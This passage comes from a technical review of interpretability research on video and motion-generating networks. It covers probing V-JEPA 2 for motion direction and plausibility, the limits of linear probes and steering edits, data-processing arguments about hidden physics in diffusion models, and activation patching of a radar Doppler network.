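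How sharp the jump looks also depends on the analysis. Leesangoh's *PEZ Reproduction*, an independent attempt to repeat the experiments, obtained an R² for direction of 0.33 at layer 0 and 0.82 at layer 8. But the original paper left out details such as how to group the videos for testing, so Leesangoh tried many combinations and kept the one whose results looked most like the original. This shows that the jump can be reproduced, but not that it would survive other reasonable choices. For plausibility, accuracy rose from 52 to 74 per cent on individual clips, and from 73 to 100 per cent when Leesangoh compared possible and impossible clips from the same scene.

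### Blocking nearby attention

Some attention heads in the zone attend mainly to nearby patches and moments. To test whether this matters, Joseph and colleagues blocked each position from attending to others within a certain distance, only in the zone's layers, and rescaled the remaining attention weights to add up to one. They checked for general damage with ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs.

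| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last row is the most striking, because blocking attention within three patches or within one time step hardly affects direction, but blocking both destroys it. The network can evidently obtain the direction in more than one way. The combined block barely changes the network's recognition of photographs, so it doesn't disable the network as a whole. But photographs contain no motion, so a task such as recognizing actions would better test whether the block damages the processing of time in general.

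Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility share a computational mechanism, but the results in the table fit two partly separate mechanisms at least as well. Blocking three time steps reduces plausibility almost to chance but leaves an R² of 0.83 for direction, while the combined block nearly eliminates direction and leaves plausibility well above chance. Blocking three time steps is also a fairly broad intervention, because it cuts every position off from at least four of the clip's eight steps. The table doesn't include the same blocks in other layers, which would show whether these effects are specific to the zone.

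### The ring and the dozens of dimensions

Many individual units in the zone respond to direction. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's activation y with

y = β₀ + β₁cos θ + β₂sin θ

where θ is the ball's direction. This curve has one peak, the unit's preferred direction, and falls off smoothly on either side. The preferred directions covered the full circle. Plotting the sine and cosine components against each other gives a ring, with neighbouring directions next to each other. The fitted curve gives every unit a preferred direction by construction, so the interesting results are how well it fits and how evenly the units cover the circle. The researchers found no such ring for speed.

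Changing the units along this ring had little effect on the decoded direction, so the researchers measured how widely the network spreads the information. They trained a probe, removed from the activations everything it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating until the probes failed. At the zone, this took about 40 to 50 rounds for direction and about 20 for plausibility.

They then used these probes to edit the activations at layer 8 to make the ball appear to move at 90 degrees, whatever its true direction. A separate probe, trained on other videos, measured the result. Before the edit, its readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Edits based on one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, but with 20 probes the error fell to 11.9 degrees.

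Redundancy could explain why this took so many dimensions. Suppose a layer holds 20 copies of the direction and a probe averages them. If the ball is moving at 270 degrees, changing five copies to 90 degrees still leaves the average pointing at 270. The average reverses only once more than half the copies have changed. The same would happen in a physics engine that kept 20 copies of every velocity, so the number of dimensions doesn't show that the network lacks a velocity variable.

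The steering experiment also doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses the direction. The researchers edited layer 8 and read the result from the same layer, so they didn't measure any effect on later layers. They contrast their result with language models, where changing one or a few directions is often enough, but researchers usually score those edits by the text the model then writes. An edit can affect a probe's reading and a model's output very differently. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), researchers edited a fluid-prediction network along a direction that tracked enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls. A shift of two standard deviations changed the enstrophy of the predicted flow by only about 1 to 5 per cent. In two of three training runs, this was within the range that random edits produced.

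A stronger test would pass the edited activations to V-JEPA 2's predictor and check whether it predicts a ball moving in the new direction. The prediction can't be watched as video because, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out, networks of this type don't turn their predictions back into pixels. But a researcher could compare the predicted activations with those from a real video of the new motion, or read them with a probe. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) used the probe method for depth, applying a probe trained on real V-JEPA 2 activations to the network's own predictions.

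### Does near-orthogonality rule out a physics engine?

The main argument against an engine is geometric. A linear probe's coefficients define a direction in the 1,024-dimensional activation space, and the directions for one physical quantity together span a subspace. Joseph and colleagues reason that if the network judged plausibility by reading its representation of motion, the subspaces for plausibility and motion direction should overlap. But the average angle between them is about 69 degrees at layer 8, and the motion-direction subspace captures only 7 to 13 per cent of the plausibility subspace across most of the network.

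At layer 8, the subspaces for direction and plausibility overlap by 12.9 per cent, about what chance would produce. In a space with d dimensions, a random subspace with k dimensions captures on average a fraction k/d of any other subspace. Direction has 136 dimensions by the researchers' count (which depends on when the repeated probing stops), so the expected overlap is 136/1,024, or 13.3 per cent. Speed is further from plausibility, at about 81 degrees, but its subspace has only 28 dimensions, so an angle of about that size is also expected by chance.

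Chance-level overlap between probes does not rule out "representational reuse and shared latent-variable explanations", as Joseph and colleagues say it does, because a network can compute one quantity from another and store the result elsewhere. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and three activations hold its velocity before the screen (v₁), its velocity afterwards (v₂) and the size of the difference (p = |v₁ − v₂|). A probe for the first velocity uses only v₁, and a probe for an impossible change of motion uses only p. The two probe directions are 90 degrees apart, even though the network calculated p from the velocities. A real physics engine also stores a body's velocity separately from anything it computes from that velocity.

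The two tasks also needn't involve the same variables. An engine could detect that an object had changed shape without using its direction of motion. To test whether the network reuses direction when judging plausibility, a researcher could overwrite the direction at layer 8, run the remaining layers, and check whether the network's response to an impossible trajectory changes. If the response changed, the plausibility judgement would depend on direction, whatever the angle between their subspaces.

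The study rules out some simple accounts that the surprise scores left open. V-JEPA 2 doesn't represent direction independently of position in its first layers, and it doesn't confine direction to one pair of activations. But a physics engine also needs rules for updating its variables, and the probes tested only for the variables. The ICML version of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, from July 2026, compares the progression from speed to direction with the primate visual system and calls the representations "brain-like", but it still argues against compact engine variables.

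### Other video networks, layer by layer

Later studies agree only partly about where in a network plausibility becomes readable. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduces the rise at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2, and reports that plausibility is also most readable there in three diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) probed each network at four depths. On one benchmark, a small neural network used as a probe scored 52 per cent a quarter of the way through V-JEPA 2 and 86 per cent at the last layer, which is consistent with a rise but not with a fall towards the output.

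Probe accuracy hardly rises across the layers of VideoMAE, an earlier network. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports 69.8 per cent at layer 0 and a peak of 70.1 per cent at layer 5, and describes this as consistent with a zone a third of the way through the network. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test groups, so the results are closer to a plateau that begins at the first layer.

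Kneifl and colleagues found that speed, direction, momentum and gravity became readable within the first blocks of three video generators and stayed readable to the end. For robot actions, *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) shows a mostly gradual rise in V-JEPA 2, from an R² of 0.19 in the first block to 0.41 in the third, 0.44 at layer 8 and about 0.52 in the sixteenth. Layer 8 is where Joseph and colleagues found the jump for direction. These results don't contradict theirs, because a robot's action isn't the same as an object's direction of motion, but they show that physical information in general doesn't become readable at a fixed depth.

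In Kneifl and colleagues' networks, averaging only the activations around the moving object, 1 to 2 per cent of the total, gave better readings than averaging those across the whole scene, as one would expect of an engine. The object-centred probes also carried over to new scenes, for example when a can replaced the ball or the camera moved. The researchers adjusted only the scale and offset of each probe, using ten videos of the new scene. The median R² was then 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 for both in the original scenes, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora.

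Probes that averaged over the whole scene mostly failed this test, with a median R² of 0.03 after a change of background. Joseph and colleagues' main probes also averaged over the whole scene, so they could miss variables that belong to particular objects. However, success in a new scene doesn't show that a network uses the same representation of velocity for several tasks, and Kneifl and colleagues didn't test this.

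### What linear probes miss

Punzo and colleagues compared a linear probe, a small neural network and an attention probe on pairs of very similar videos, one plausible and one not. A pair counted only if the probe classified both videos correctly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The first two probes received the same averaged activations, while the attention probe received the activations at every position and could compare them.

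| Network | Linear probe | Small neural network | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

For V-JEPA 2, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added 38 points on the same input. The averaged activations therefore contain a lot of information about plausibility that a linear probe can't extract.

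*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows how a simple operation can make such information readable. Wan compresses a video into a grid of numbers before processing it. Linear readouts of this grid stayed within about five percentage points of chance when choosing the physically possible video from a pair. When Ghorbani took the absolute size of the change in each region from one moment to the next, a linear readout was right 78 per cent of the time. The absolute value probably matters because an object vanishing and an object appearing from nowhere are both impossible, but they change the numbers in opposite directions. If a linear readout's score rises for one change, it falls for the opposite change.

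The same limitation applies to parts of the study by Joseph and colleagues. Their plausibility result doesn't rest on linear probes alone, because they also used a more powerful probe. But their subspaces contain only what linear probes can read, so their comparison of angles would miss any nonlinear code that plausibility and direction might share.

More powerful probes have the opposite problem, because they may compute part of the answer themselves. An attention probe might detect that an object has vanished by comparing activations that only record where the object was at each moment. Punzo and colleagues' random-label control reduced the attention probe's score for V-JEPA 2 from 94 to 9 per cent, so the probe wasn't succeeding by memorization. But the control doesn't show whether the network or the probe made the comparison. Shuffling the frames cut the score by about 30 points, which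 suggests that the result depends partly on the order of events. On the IntPhys 2 benchmark, however, shuffling didn't change the attention probe's score for V-JEPA 2.1.

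## Whether models hold physics that their outputs do not show

Networks that generate video still break physical laws. A ball may sink through a cushion, or an egg may hit a rock and bounce off intact. Yet researchers can read speed, direction and gravity from the activations of such networks, and some conclude that the physics is present inside but is lost when the network generates the video. If they are right, a failed output test reveals little about what a network represents.

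### Output tests that video generators fail

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, compared generated videos with film of real experiments. They staged 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each one twice from three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a written description. It then generates the next five seconds.

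The resulting score, Physics-IQ, combines four comparisons with the real continuation: where things move, when they move, how much they move, and how closely the pixels match. The comparison of where things move is

spatial IoU = (area where both videos show movement) / (area where at least one does)

Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the score is scaled to give a second real take 100. The best generator in January 2025 scored 29.5. How realistic a generator's videos looked was only weakly related to its score.

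Newer generators do better. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of models from NVIDIA, reports that Cosmos3-Super scored 43.8 when given a single frame and 59.7 when given three seconds of video. Part of that difference is probably because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

These scores also depend on much besides physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the physics, such as rotating apparatus. After they corrected both problems, six generators scored between about 25 and 35. Rewriting the descriptions raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera moved less. Sora 2 had scored 40.6 with the old descriptions in October 2025, so the service itself had apparently changed. Rädsch and colleagues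 also acknowledge that a video can lose points for showing a different but equally possible outcome.

A generator's score can rise without any change to its weights. In *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026), a language model plans the next short event in a scene, and a frozen generator draws it. If measurements show that the event didn't happen, the generator tries again. On the corrected benchmark, this method raised three generators' scores by an average of 5.75 points when they started from a single frame. The generators could evidently draw events they had failed to produce alone, but the language model supplied much of the physics.

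Selecting among a model's outputs gives cleaner evidence. When NVIDIA's researchers generated several videos and kept the one that a second network rated highest, Cosmos3-Super's single-frame score rose from 43.8 to 48.9. The generator made the better videos itself, so one bad sample doesn't show that it can't produce the right outcome.

### Plausibility inside a generator

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which remove noise over many steps. To save computation, they work on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, which a separate network later turns into pixels. At every step, a transformer receives the noisy latent and calculates how to change it.

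This makes it awkward to probe a diffusion model with a real video, because the model never generated that video and so has no activations for it. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues ran the generation process backwards. If Z(t) is the latent at time t, from pure noise at 0 to a clean video at 1, and v is the change that the transformer calculates, then a forward step is

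Z(t + Δt) = Z(t) + Δt · v(Z(t), t)

and a backward step is approximately

Z(t) ≈ Z(t + Δt) − Δt · v(Z(t + Δt), t + Δt)

The backward step is approximate because it uses the change calculated at the wrong end of the interval. The researchers turned a video into noise with 100 such steps, and running the model forwards from that noise reproduced the video with only minor flaws.

They did this with three fairly small generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX, and averaged each block's activations over the whole video. Linear probes then classified videos as possible or impossible, using videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, a similar benchmark that includes violations of gravity and solidity. At the halfway point between noise and clean video, the probes on Wan averaged 81.27 per cent accuracy across its blocks, compared with 71.36 per cent for V-JEPA 2. Other probes recovered a thrown ball's starting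 velocity with an R² of 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the other two generators.

A linear probe on the clean latent, before the transformer processed it, was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Esmati and colleagues therefore concluded that the transformer constructs the physical signal itself, and that such models "know more than they show".

The evidence that the models' outputs do not show this physics is indirect. The researchers relied on other studies for how often these three generators break physical laws, and did not measure it themselves. Recognizing an impossible event is also a different task from generating a possible one. A person may notice that a shadow in a painting falls the wrong way and still be unable to paint it correctly. Even recognition was limited on the harder IntPhys 2 videos, where the probes were right only 55 to 68 per cent of the time.

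### Speed, momentum and gravity

Kneifl and colleagues probed larger generators for physical quantities. They added noise to the latents of simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown balls, then ran the transformer once on each video's noisy latents. At the highest noise level, where the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal, a linear probe on the transformer's input did no better than chance, but probes on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX already predicted a rolling ball's speed and direction accurately.

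The difference was clearest for gravity, which determines how a thrown ball's velocity changes and so can't be read from a single frame. Each time step of the clean latent combines several frames, but a probe on one time step reached an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.41 to 0.81 for a probe on the activations for the same time step.

Probes could also read total momentum in the collision videos, but a probe for one quantity may partly read another. The size of the momentum had a correlation of 0.85 with kinetic energy, because both depend on the balls' mass and speed.

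Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the transformers "add information beyond their input". In the strict sense of "information", that is impossible.

### Why a later layer can't contain more information

Information theory measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about y, a quantity called the mutual information I(y; X). If a network computes Z from X and has no other source of information about y, then

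I(y; Z) ≤ I(y; X)

Under the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. Notes written from a book alone can be clearer than the book, but they can't contain more information about its plot.

Suppose that A is 1 if an object is present at the start of a video and 0 if it isn't, and that B records the same thing at the end. All four combinations are equally common. Let y be 1 if the object has appeared or vanished, and 0 otherwise. A and B together determine y, but the best linear formula in A and B always gives 0.5, with an R² of 0. If a layer computes (A − B)², a linear probe on that layer has an R² of 1, even though the layer has added no information about y.

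Usable information captures this difference:

usable information = smallest average error without X − smallest average error with X

where the chosen family of readouts, such as all linear formulas, sets how small the error can be. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. In the example it rises from nothing to the maximum for linear readouts, but stays the same for readouts that can square a difference.

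Kneifl and colleagues' results fit this account. In very noisy latents, each number is almost useless alone, but a transformer can combine many thousands of them and recover a signal that a linear probe misses. The result for gravity is slightly different, because one time step of the latent lacks most of the information, and the transformer uses attention to gather it from the other time steps. In both cases, everything the transformer finds was already in its complete input.

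An experiment in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* also shows that near-chance probe accuracy doesn't prove that information is missing from a model's latents. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the original video with only mild loss of quality, so the intermediate latents must have kept nearly everything about the event. But the accuracy of the probes on Wan fell from 82 to 57 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the physics depends on following the model's path exactly.

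### Reading the latent less simply

The same objection applies to the chance-level result for the clean latent. Averaging the latent over time removes the order of events, so a linear probe on the average can't distinguish a video from one with the same frames rearranged. In Ghorbani's test on 360 IntPhys videos, keeping the time steps separate didn't help linear probes. Giving them the absolute size of local changes in Wan's latent did raise the score for pairs, to 78 per cent.

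With randomly shuffled labels, 95 per cent of scores for a similar readout were below 57 per cent. When Ghorbani averaged each time step over the whole picture instead of dividing it into 16 regions, the absolute change gave just 57 per cent, presumably because an impossible event usually affects only a small part of the picture.

This refutes the claim that the clean latent contains no signal of plausibility. The transformer still probably makes plausibility much easier to read. The 81 per cent figure for Wan is for judging one video at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, and on single videos Ghorbani's best readout was right 62 per cent of the time.

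### The model's own estimate

Ghorbani's main experiment addresses the other half of the claim, that activations hold more than a model shows. At each step, a diffusion model has a running estimate of its final output. It computes this estimate from its activations and the noisy input, and in some designs also from the prompt. For a model that doesn't use the prompt separately in that calculation, the data-processing inequality gives

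I(y; estimate) ≤ I(y; activations and noisy input) ≤ I(y; noisy input and prompt)

The estimate can't contain information about the outcome that the activations and noisy input lack. A probe on the activations might do better than one on the estimate simply because the same information is easier to read there. But the activations could also contain more of this information than the estimate does, so researchers have to measure whether they do.

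Ghorbani tried to find such hidden knowledge and use it to stop bad samples early. The experiment used models that turn a sentence into six seconds of human movement. These models output joint positions, so anyone can calculate the physics from the estimate at any step, without a camera or an object tracker. Ghorbani recorded 6,000 motions from two versions of a model called MDM, one using 50 steps and the other 1,000, and 3,000 motions from another model called MotionDiffuse. Further runs used prompts about jumping.

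One of the quantities was balance. Let c be the position of the body's centre of mass above the floor plan, ċ its horizontal velocity, and h its height. The point

c + ċ / √(g/h)

is slightly ahead of the centre of mass in the direction of movement. For someone walking at 1 metre per second with a centre of mass 1 metre high, it is about 32 centimetres ahead. Balance is the distance from this point to the edge of the area under the feet, with a positive sign if the point lies inside.

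After 20 per cent of the steps in the shorter version of MDM, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.838. Calculating balance directly from the model's estimate of that motion at the same step gave 0.783, and a linear probe on the estimate gave 0.723. By the usual standard, the layer contained information about balance that the estimate didn't show.

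Ghorbani then chose between linear readouts and small neural networks for each input and tuned them in the same way. The readout of the estimate also received quantities calculated from the estimate, such as its balance. A third readout received both the estimate and the layer, and could ignore the layer if it didn't help. The table gives each readout's R² after 20 per cent of the steps.

| Quantity | Model | Estimate | Layer | Both |
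|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | MDM, 50 steps | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| Balance | MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| Fall rate of jumps | MDM, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate of jumps | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 |
| Fall rate of jumps | MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

For balance, the layer no longer predicts better than the estimate, and adding it to the estimate doesn't improve the prediction. The same was true of whether the body was in the air. The change is large for MotionDiffuse, where calculating balance directly from the estimate gave an R² of only 0.124. Most of the information was in the estimate, but not in a form that the standard formula could use. A trained readout can correct for regular errors in a rough estimate, which the formula cannot do.

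Ghorbani tested whether the method could detect a real gain by adding an artificial signal to the layer. The signal was designed to raise the R² for balance by 0.005. The measured gain was 0.013, compared with 0.000 for the layer without the signal.

The evidence that the estimate beats the layer is weaker than the evidence that the layer adds nothing. On MDM, the two roughly tied when the estimate's readout didn't receive the calculated quantities. The estimate's lead for balance also shrank from 0.060 with 100 training prompts to 0.026 with 200, so the layer could catch up with more data. Ghorbani says that a stronger readout might find something extra in the layers.

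### The exception

The fall rate is a jumping body's downward acceleration, found by fitting a parabola to the height of its centre of mass. Adding a layer raised the R² by about 0.08 for both versions of MDM. For MotionDiffuse the gain was about 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repetitions with different training splits.

The gain on the shorter version of MDM survived several checks. The estimate was already in the air in 92 per cent of the relevant frames, and the layer still added 0.069 there, so the gain didn't come only from recognizing when the jump happens. Giving the readout the prompt didn't remove the gain either.

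MDM's last layer has 512 activations for each frame, which a fixed linear formula reduces to 263 numbers. The formula must therefore discard some directions in the activations, and these could contain information about the fall rate. However, the sampler normally carries only the estimate and the noisy motion forward to the next step, and adds fresh noise. Any other information in the activations can affect the result only if the network computes it again from the next noisy motion.

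This probably explains why the advantage is temporary. It fell to 0.043 after 40 per cent of the steps and below 0.02 after 60 per cent. It has to reach zero by the end, when the estimate determines the finished motion.

### Predicting the output is not the same as knowing the law

Ghorbani's models do break physical laws. On ordinary prompts, the shorter version of MDM produced bodies that floated in about 4 per cent of frames and the longer version in about 9 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent in real recordings. But the readouts had to predict the motion the model produced, whether or not it obeyed those laws. If a layer represented the correct acceleration of 9.8 m/s² while the body floated, it would score badly on this test, because the acceleration in the generated motion would be close to zero.

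The experiment therefore shows that the layers rarely predict the model's output better than its estimate does, but not whether they contain a correct law that the output breaks. The video studies, by contrast, compare activations with the correct physics of real or simulated videos but not with the model's own mistakes.

Researchers could test this directly by having a video generator drop a ball, measuring the ball's acceleration in the finished video, and reading gravity from the activations during generation. If the ball falls at 5 m/s² but the probe reads 9.8, the correct value was present in the activations but did not reach the video. If the probe also reads 5, the error was already in the activations. Ghorbani suggests measuring the fall rate of a tracked object in generated videos. Kneifl and colleagues' probes for gravity would be a natural starting point for the other measurement,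 though they would have to be accurate enough to distinguish the two values.

### Five checks for claims of hidden physics

Ghorbani proposes five checks before anyone concludes that a generator holds more than it shows:

- Read the model's own estimate with the same kinds of readout as the activations, tuned equally well. Report how much each layer adds, and plant a known signal to confirm that the method would find a real gain.
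- Compare samples that share a prompt or scene, so that a readout can't succeed by recognizing the prompt. Repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data.
- Try simple fixed transformations of the input before concluding that a property is absent from it.
- Find out what makes the measured quantity vary. A score for gravity may mostly reflect whether bodies float or fall, and not how fast they fall.
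- When using a probe to stop bad samples early, compare it with scoring the estimate, and report how much computing a perfect detector would save.

Stopping any motion whose estimate already showed floating saved 3 to 10 per cent of the computing. Using probes trained on the layers to decide when to stop saved about as much. Even a perfect detector would have saved only 7 to 23 per cent.

Ghorbani's own conclusion also changed with more training data. In a pilot study with 52 training prompts, calculating balance directly from the estimate scored 0.832, while a linear probe on the best layer scored 0.814. With about 200 prompts, the probe scored higher.

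### When a failed test is evidence of absence

A failed output test is evidence that a representation is absent only to the extent that a network with the representation would have passed. Suppose that the chance of absence is 50 per cent before the test, and that a network without the representation fails 99 per cent of the time. If a network with it would fail 10 per cent of the time, a failure raises the chance of absence to

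0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10) ≈ 91 per cent

But if a network with the representation would fail 90 per cent of the time for other reasons, the chance rises only to about 52 per cent. Physics-IQ is closer to this second case, because a moving camera, an unclear description or an unlucky sample can lower the score of a generator that represents the relevant quantity.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a network lacks the physics if the input determines the right answer, training rewarded that answer, and the failure persists across different wordings and repeated samples. Even then, the network may encode the physics in a form it cannot use. Liao and Cao's pendulum network encoded energy perfectly but did not use it, so it could have failed a test that required using energy even though a probe found energy encoded.

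The data-processing inequality provides a stricter test of whether a network has lost information. If two inputs with different physics produce identical activations throughout a layer, and nothing bypasses that layer, no later layer can distinguish them. Researchers could apply this test to the radar networks without temporal attention, which mostly failed to reverse the predicted frequencies when the man's motion reversed. They could play one second of his walk backwards, which keeps the same positions in the opposite order and flips the sign of the correct Doppler shifts. If the activations after the averaging step are the same in both directions, the network has lost the direction of motion, and no probe on later layers could recover it. If the activations differ, they may still encode the direction, and the failure may come from how later layers use it.

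## Activation patching: finding the parts that produce Doppler consistency

Some of the radar networks pass the Doppler tests. In *LAWFUL*, Chen and colleagues looked for what produces the right response inside ST (Flat), the network with the highest FVA. It has about 3.2 million weights, and its spatial and temporal blocks each have eight attention heads and a feed-forward layer, making 18 components in all. They used activation patching to find out which of the 18 make the predicted frequencies fall when the man moves more slowly.

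Patching requires a metric to track. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) notes that for language models, this is often how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. *LAWFUL* uses agreement with a physical law.

### A common scale for the network and the law

The network turns marker positions into a spectrum of 256 signal strengths, while the Doppler law turns a velocity into a frequency. To compare them, Chen and colleagues reduce each to one frequency for the whole body. These are the same two frequencies that FVA compares.

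They then change the man's speed towards or away from the radar by a factor α. As in the reversal described earlier, the altered marker positions are

x′(t) = x′(t−1) + αΔr(t) + Δs(t)

where Δr is the part of the recorded step that lies along the line to the radar and Δs is the sideways part. With an α of 0.3, a man who approached the radar by 80 centimetres in one second now approaches by 24, with almost the same posture and the same timing of his steps.

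As in DCS, a slope m summarizes the response to each factor. If the network predicts 40, 20 and −30 Hz for three windows, and 13, 5 and −9 Hz after the man slows down, the slope is (40 × 13 + 20 × 5 + 30 × 9) / (40² + 20² + 30²), or about 0.31, close to the correct 0.3. The consistency score has the same form as DCS, with the law's slopes in place of the factors:

M = 1 − Σ(m_network − m_law)² / Σ(m_law − m̄_law)²

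with the sums running over the factors and m̄_law as the mean of the law's slopes. The network scored 0.988 out of a possible 1.

The law contributes less to this score than it appears to in the formula, because the wavelength cancels out of the law's slope. The slope is α, apart from small errors in altering the motion, so M tests only proportionality, as DCS does.

### Sufficiency and necessity

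For every window and every factor, Chen and colleagues run the network on the altered motion and save the activations of all 18 components. They then run it on the original motion and overwrite some activations with the saved ones, following Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

In the sufficiency test, they overwrite only the components of a proposed circuit. If α is 0.3 and the predicted frequency falls to about 0.3 of its original value, the circuit's activations carry the slowdown. In the necessity test, they overwrite everything except the circuit. If the circuit is necessary, the predicted frequency should not change. Each test gives a new value of M, and the deviation is 0.988 minus that value. A good circuit has a small sufficiency deviation and a large necessity deviation.

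The deviation can be much larger than 0.988 because M can be negative. Over the ten factors used for DCS, a network that ignored the slowdown would score −2.45, a deviation of 3.44.

The necessity test for a circuit is also the sufficiency test for all the other components, since both overwrite the same activations.

### Nine components out of eighteen

To find a circuit, Chen and colleagues started with no components and repeatedly added the one that reduced the sufficiency deviation most. When the circuit recovered 30 per cent of the original M, they removed any components that had become unnecessary, then continued to 40 per cent and so on up to 90. They calculated necessity only afterwards. The table gives the circuits they found, each containing the one above it. The two "unrelated" columns give the deviations when the saved activations come from a different, randomly chosen window with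 the same α.

| Size | Components added | Sufficiency | Sufficiency, unrelated | Necessity | Necessity, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Temporal feed-forward layer, temporal heads 6 and 7 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 4 | Temporal head 1 | 0.35 | 2.11 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 5 | Spatial feed-forward layer | 0.24 | 2.39 | 3.08 | 2.17 |
| 6 | Temporal head 4 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 3.19 | 2.03 |
| 9 | Temporal heads 0 and 2, spatial head 4 | 0.09 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

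The largest circuit has nine components, seven of them in the temporal block, and recovers 91 per cent of M. The other nine components barely respond to the slowdown. These results are much better evidence about the network's internals than the earlier comparison of variants with and without attention, because they come from a single trained network with fixed weights.

Although the circuit keeps 91 per cent of the whole network's M, its M of 0.896 is 0.104 short of a perfect score, compared with 0.012 for the whole network. The errors in its slopes are therefore typically about three times as large.

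Sufficiency also does not mean that the nine components could produce Doppler consistency alone, because the saved activations come from a run in which all 18 components processed the slower walk. The temporal feed-forward layer comes last, so its activations already include the effects of heads outside the circuit. Patching that layer alone reduces the deviation to 1.30, while patching any single temporal head does not reduce it below 3.0. The layer's position may explain much of this difference.

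No single component is indispensable. When Chen and colleagues let the slowdown reach every component except one, the deviation never exceeded 0.27, so it is important to patch sets of components. For an idealized class of models, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates that patching one site at a time misses 30 per cent of the possible kinds of effect when there are two sites, and 71 per cent when there are five. The *LAWFUL* search patches sets, but it builds them one component at a time, so it could miss a pair that helps only when both are present.

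### What the unrelated windows rule out

Patching in activations from unrelated windows tests whether their content matters or only their location. For the nine-component circuit, the sufficiency deviation rises from 0.09 to 3.05 when the activations come from an unrelated window. The content clearly matters, but this is expected, because activations from a different second of walking were unlikely to produce the right frequency.

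For necessity, the two deviations are much closer, at 3.50 and 3.23. Chen and colleagues count any difference in this direction as support for the circuit. The similarity seems more informative, because it shows that the nine components outside the circuit have little influence on the predicted frequency. Even replacing their activations with those from an unrelated second of walking hardly changes it.

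A more demanding control would patch other sets of nine components. There are 48,620 such sets, and many that include the temporal feed-forward layer might do fairly well. Without this comparison, it is hard to say how special the chosen nine are.

The unrelated windows also make it unclear which factors the scores cover. Chen and colleagues define the range as −1.16 to 1.16, where negative factors reverse the motion. If the circuit's activations come from an unrelated window, the predicted frequency should be nearly unrelated to the original one, and the slope should be close to zero for every factor. Over a range centred on zero, a slope near zero gives an M of about 0 and a deviation of about 1, far from the reported 3.05. Over the factors from 0.1 to 1.0 used in the output-level study, a constant slope of about 0.14 would give 3.05. The 0.988 and the circuit search therefore probably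 cover only slowed motion.

### Following velocity through the network

Patching shows which components carry the response but not what their activations represent. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted linear probes for each marker's radial velocity.

| Activations | R² |
|---|---|
| Entering the temporal block | 0.019 |
| Best single head in the circuit | 0.213 |
| All seven heads in the circuit together | 0.761 |
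| Temporal feed-forward layer | 0.556 |
| The same layer, with the attention output replaced by its average | 0.0004 |
| The nine components outside the circuit | 0.347 |

The first value is low because the network doesn't combine different instants until temporal attention. The feed-forward layer evidently gets its velocity information from the attention output, since it has none without that output.

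The heads hold more information together than their separate scores suggest. If they held unrelated information, their seven R² values would add up to the joint value, but they add up to only 0.64. We would expect this excess if some heads hold positions from different times. If one activation records that the man was 4.0 metres away at the start of the second, and another that he was 3.2 metres away at the end, neither gives his speed, but the difference between them does. However, Chen and colleagues didn't probe an untrained version of the network, and attention with random weights would also combine information from different times to some extent.

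The probes also don't show that the network represents the velocity of each marker separately. When a man walks, all 53 markers move largely with his torso, so a probe could score well on most of them by reading one velocity for the whole body. A probe for the difference between a marker's velocity and the torso's would test this better.

The most useful result is that the network encodes velocity outside the circuit but apparently doesn't use that information for the response being tested, as with energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network. A probe recovers velocity from the components outside the circuit with an R² of 0.347, better than from any single head inside it, yet the predicted frequency hardly changes when the slowdown reaches only those components. Some of the velocity information may come from posture, since the spatial heads can't compare instants but a probe of them together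 still recovers velocity with an R² of 0.12.

### Attention patterns and values

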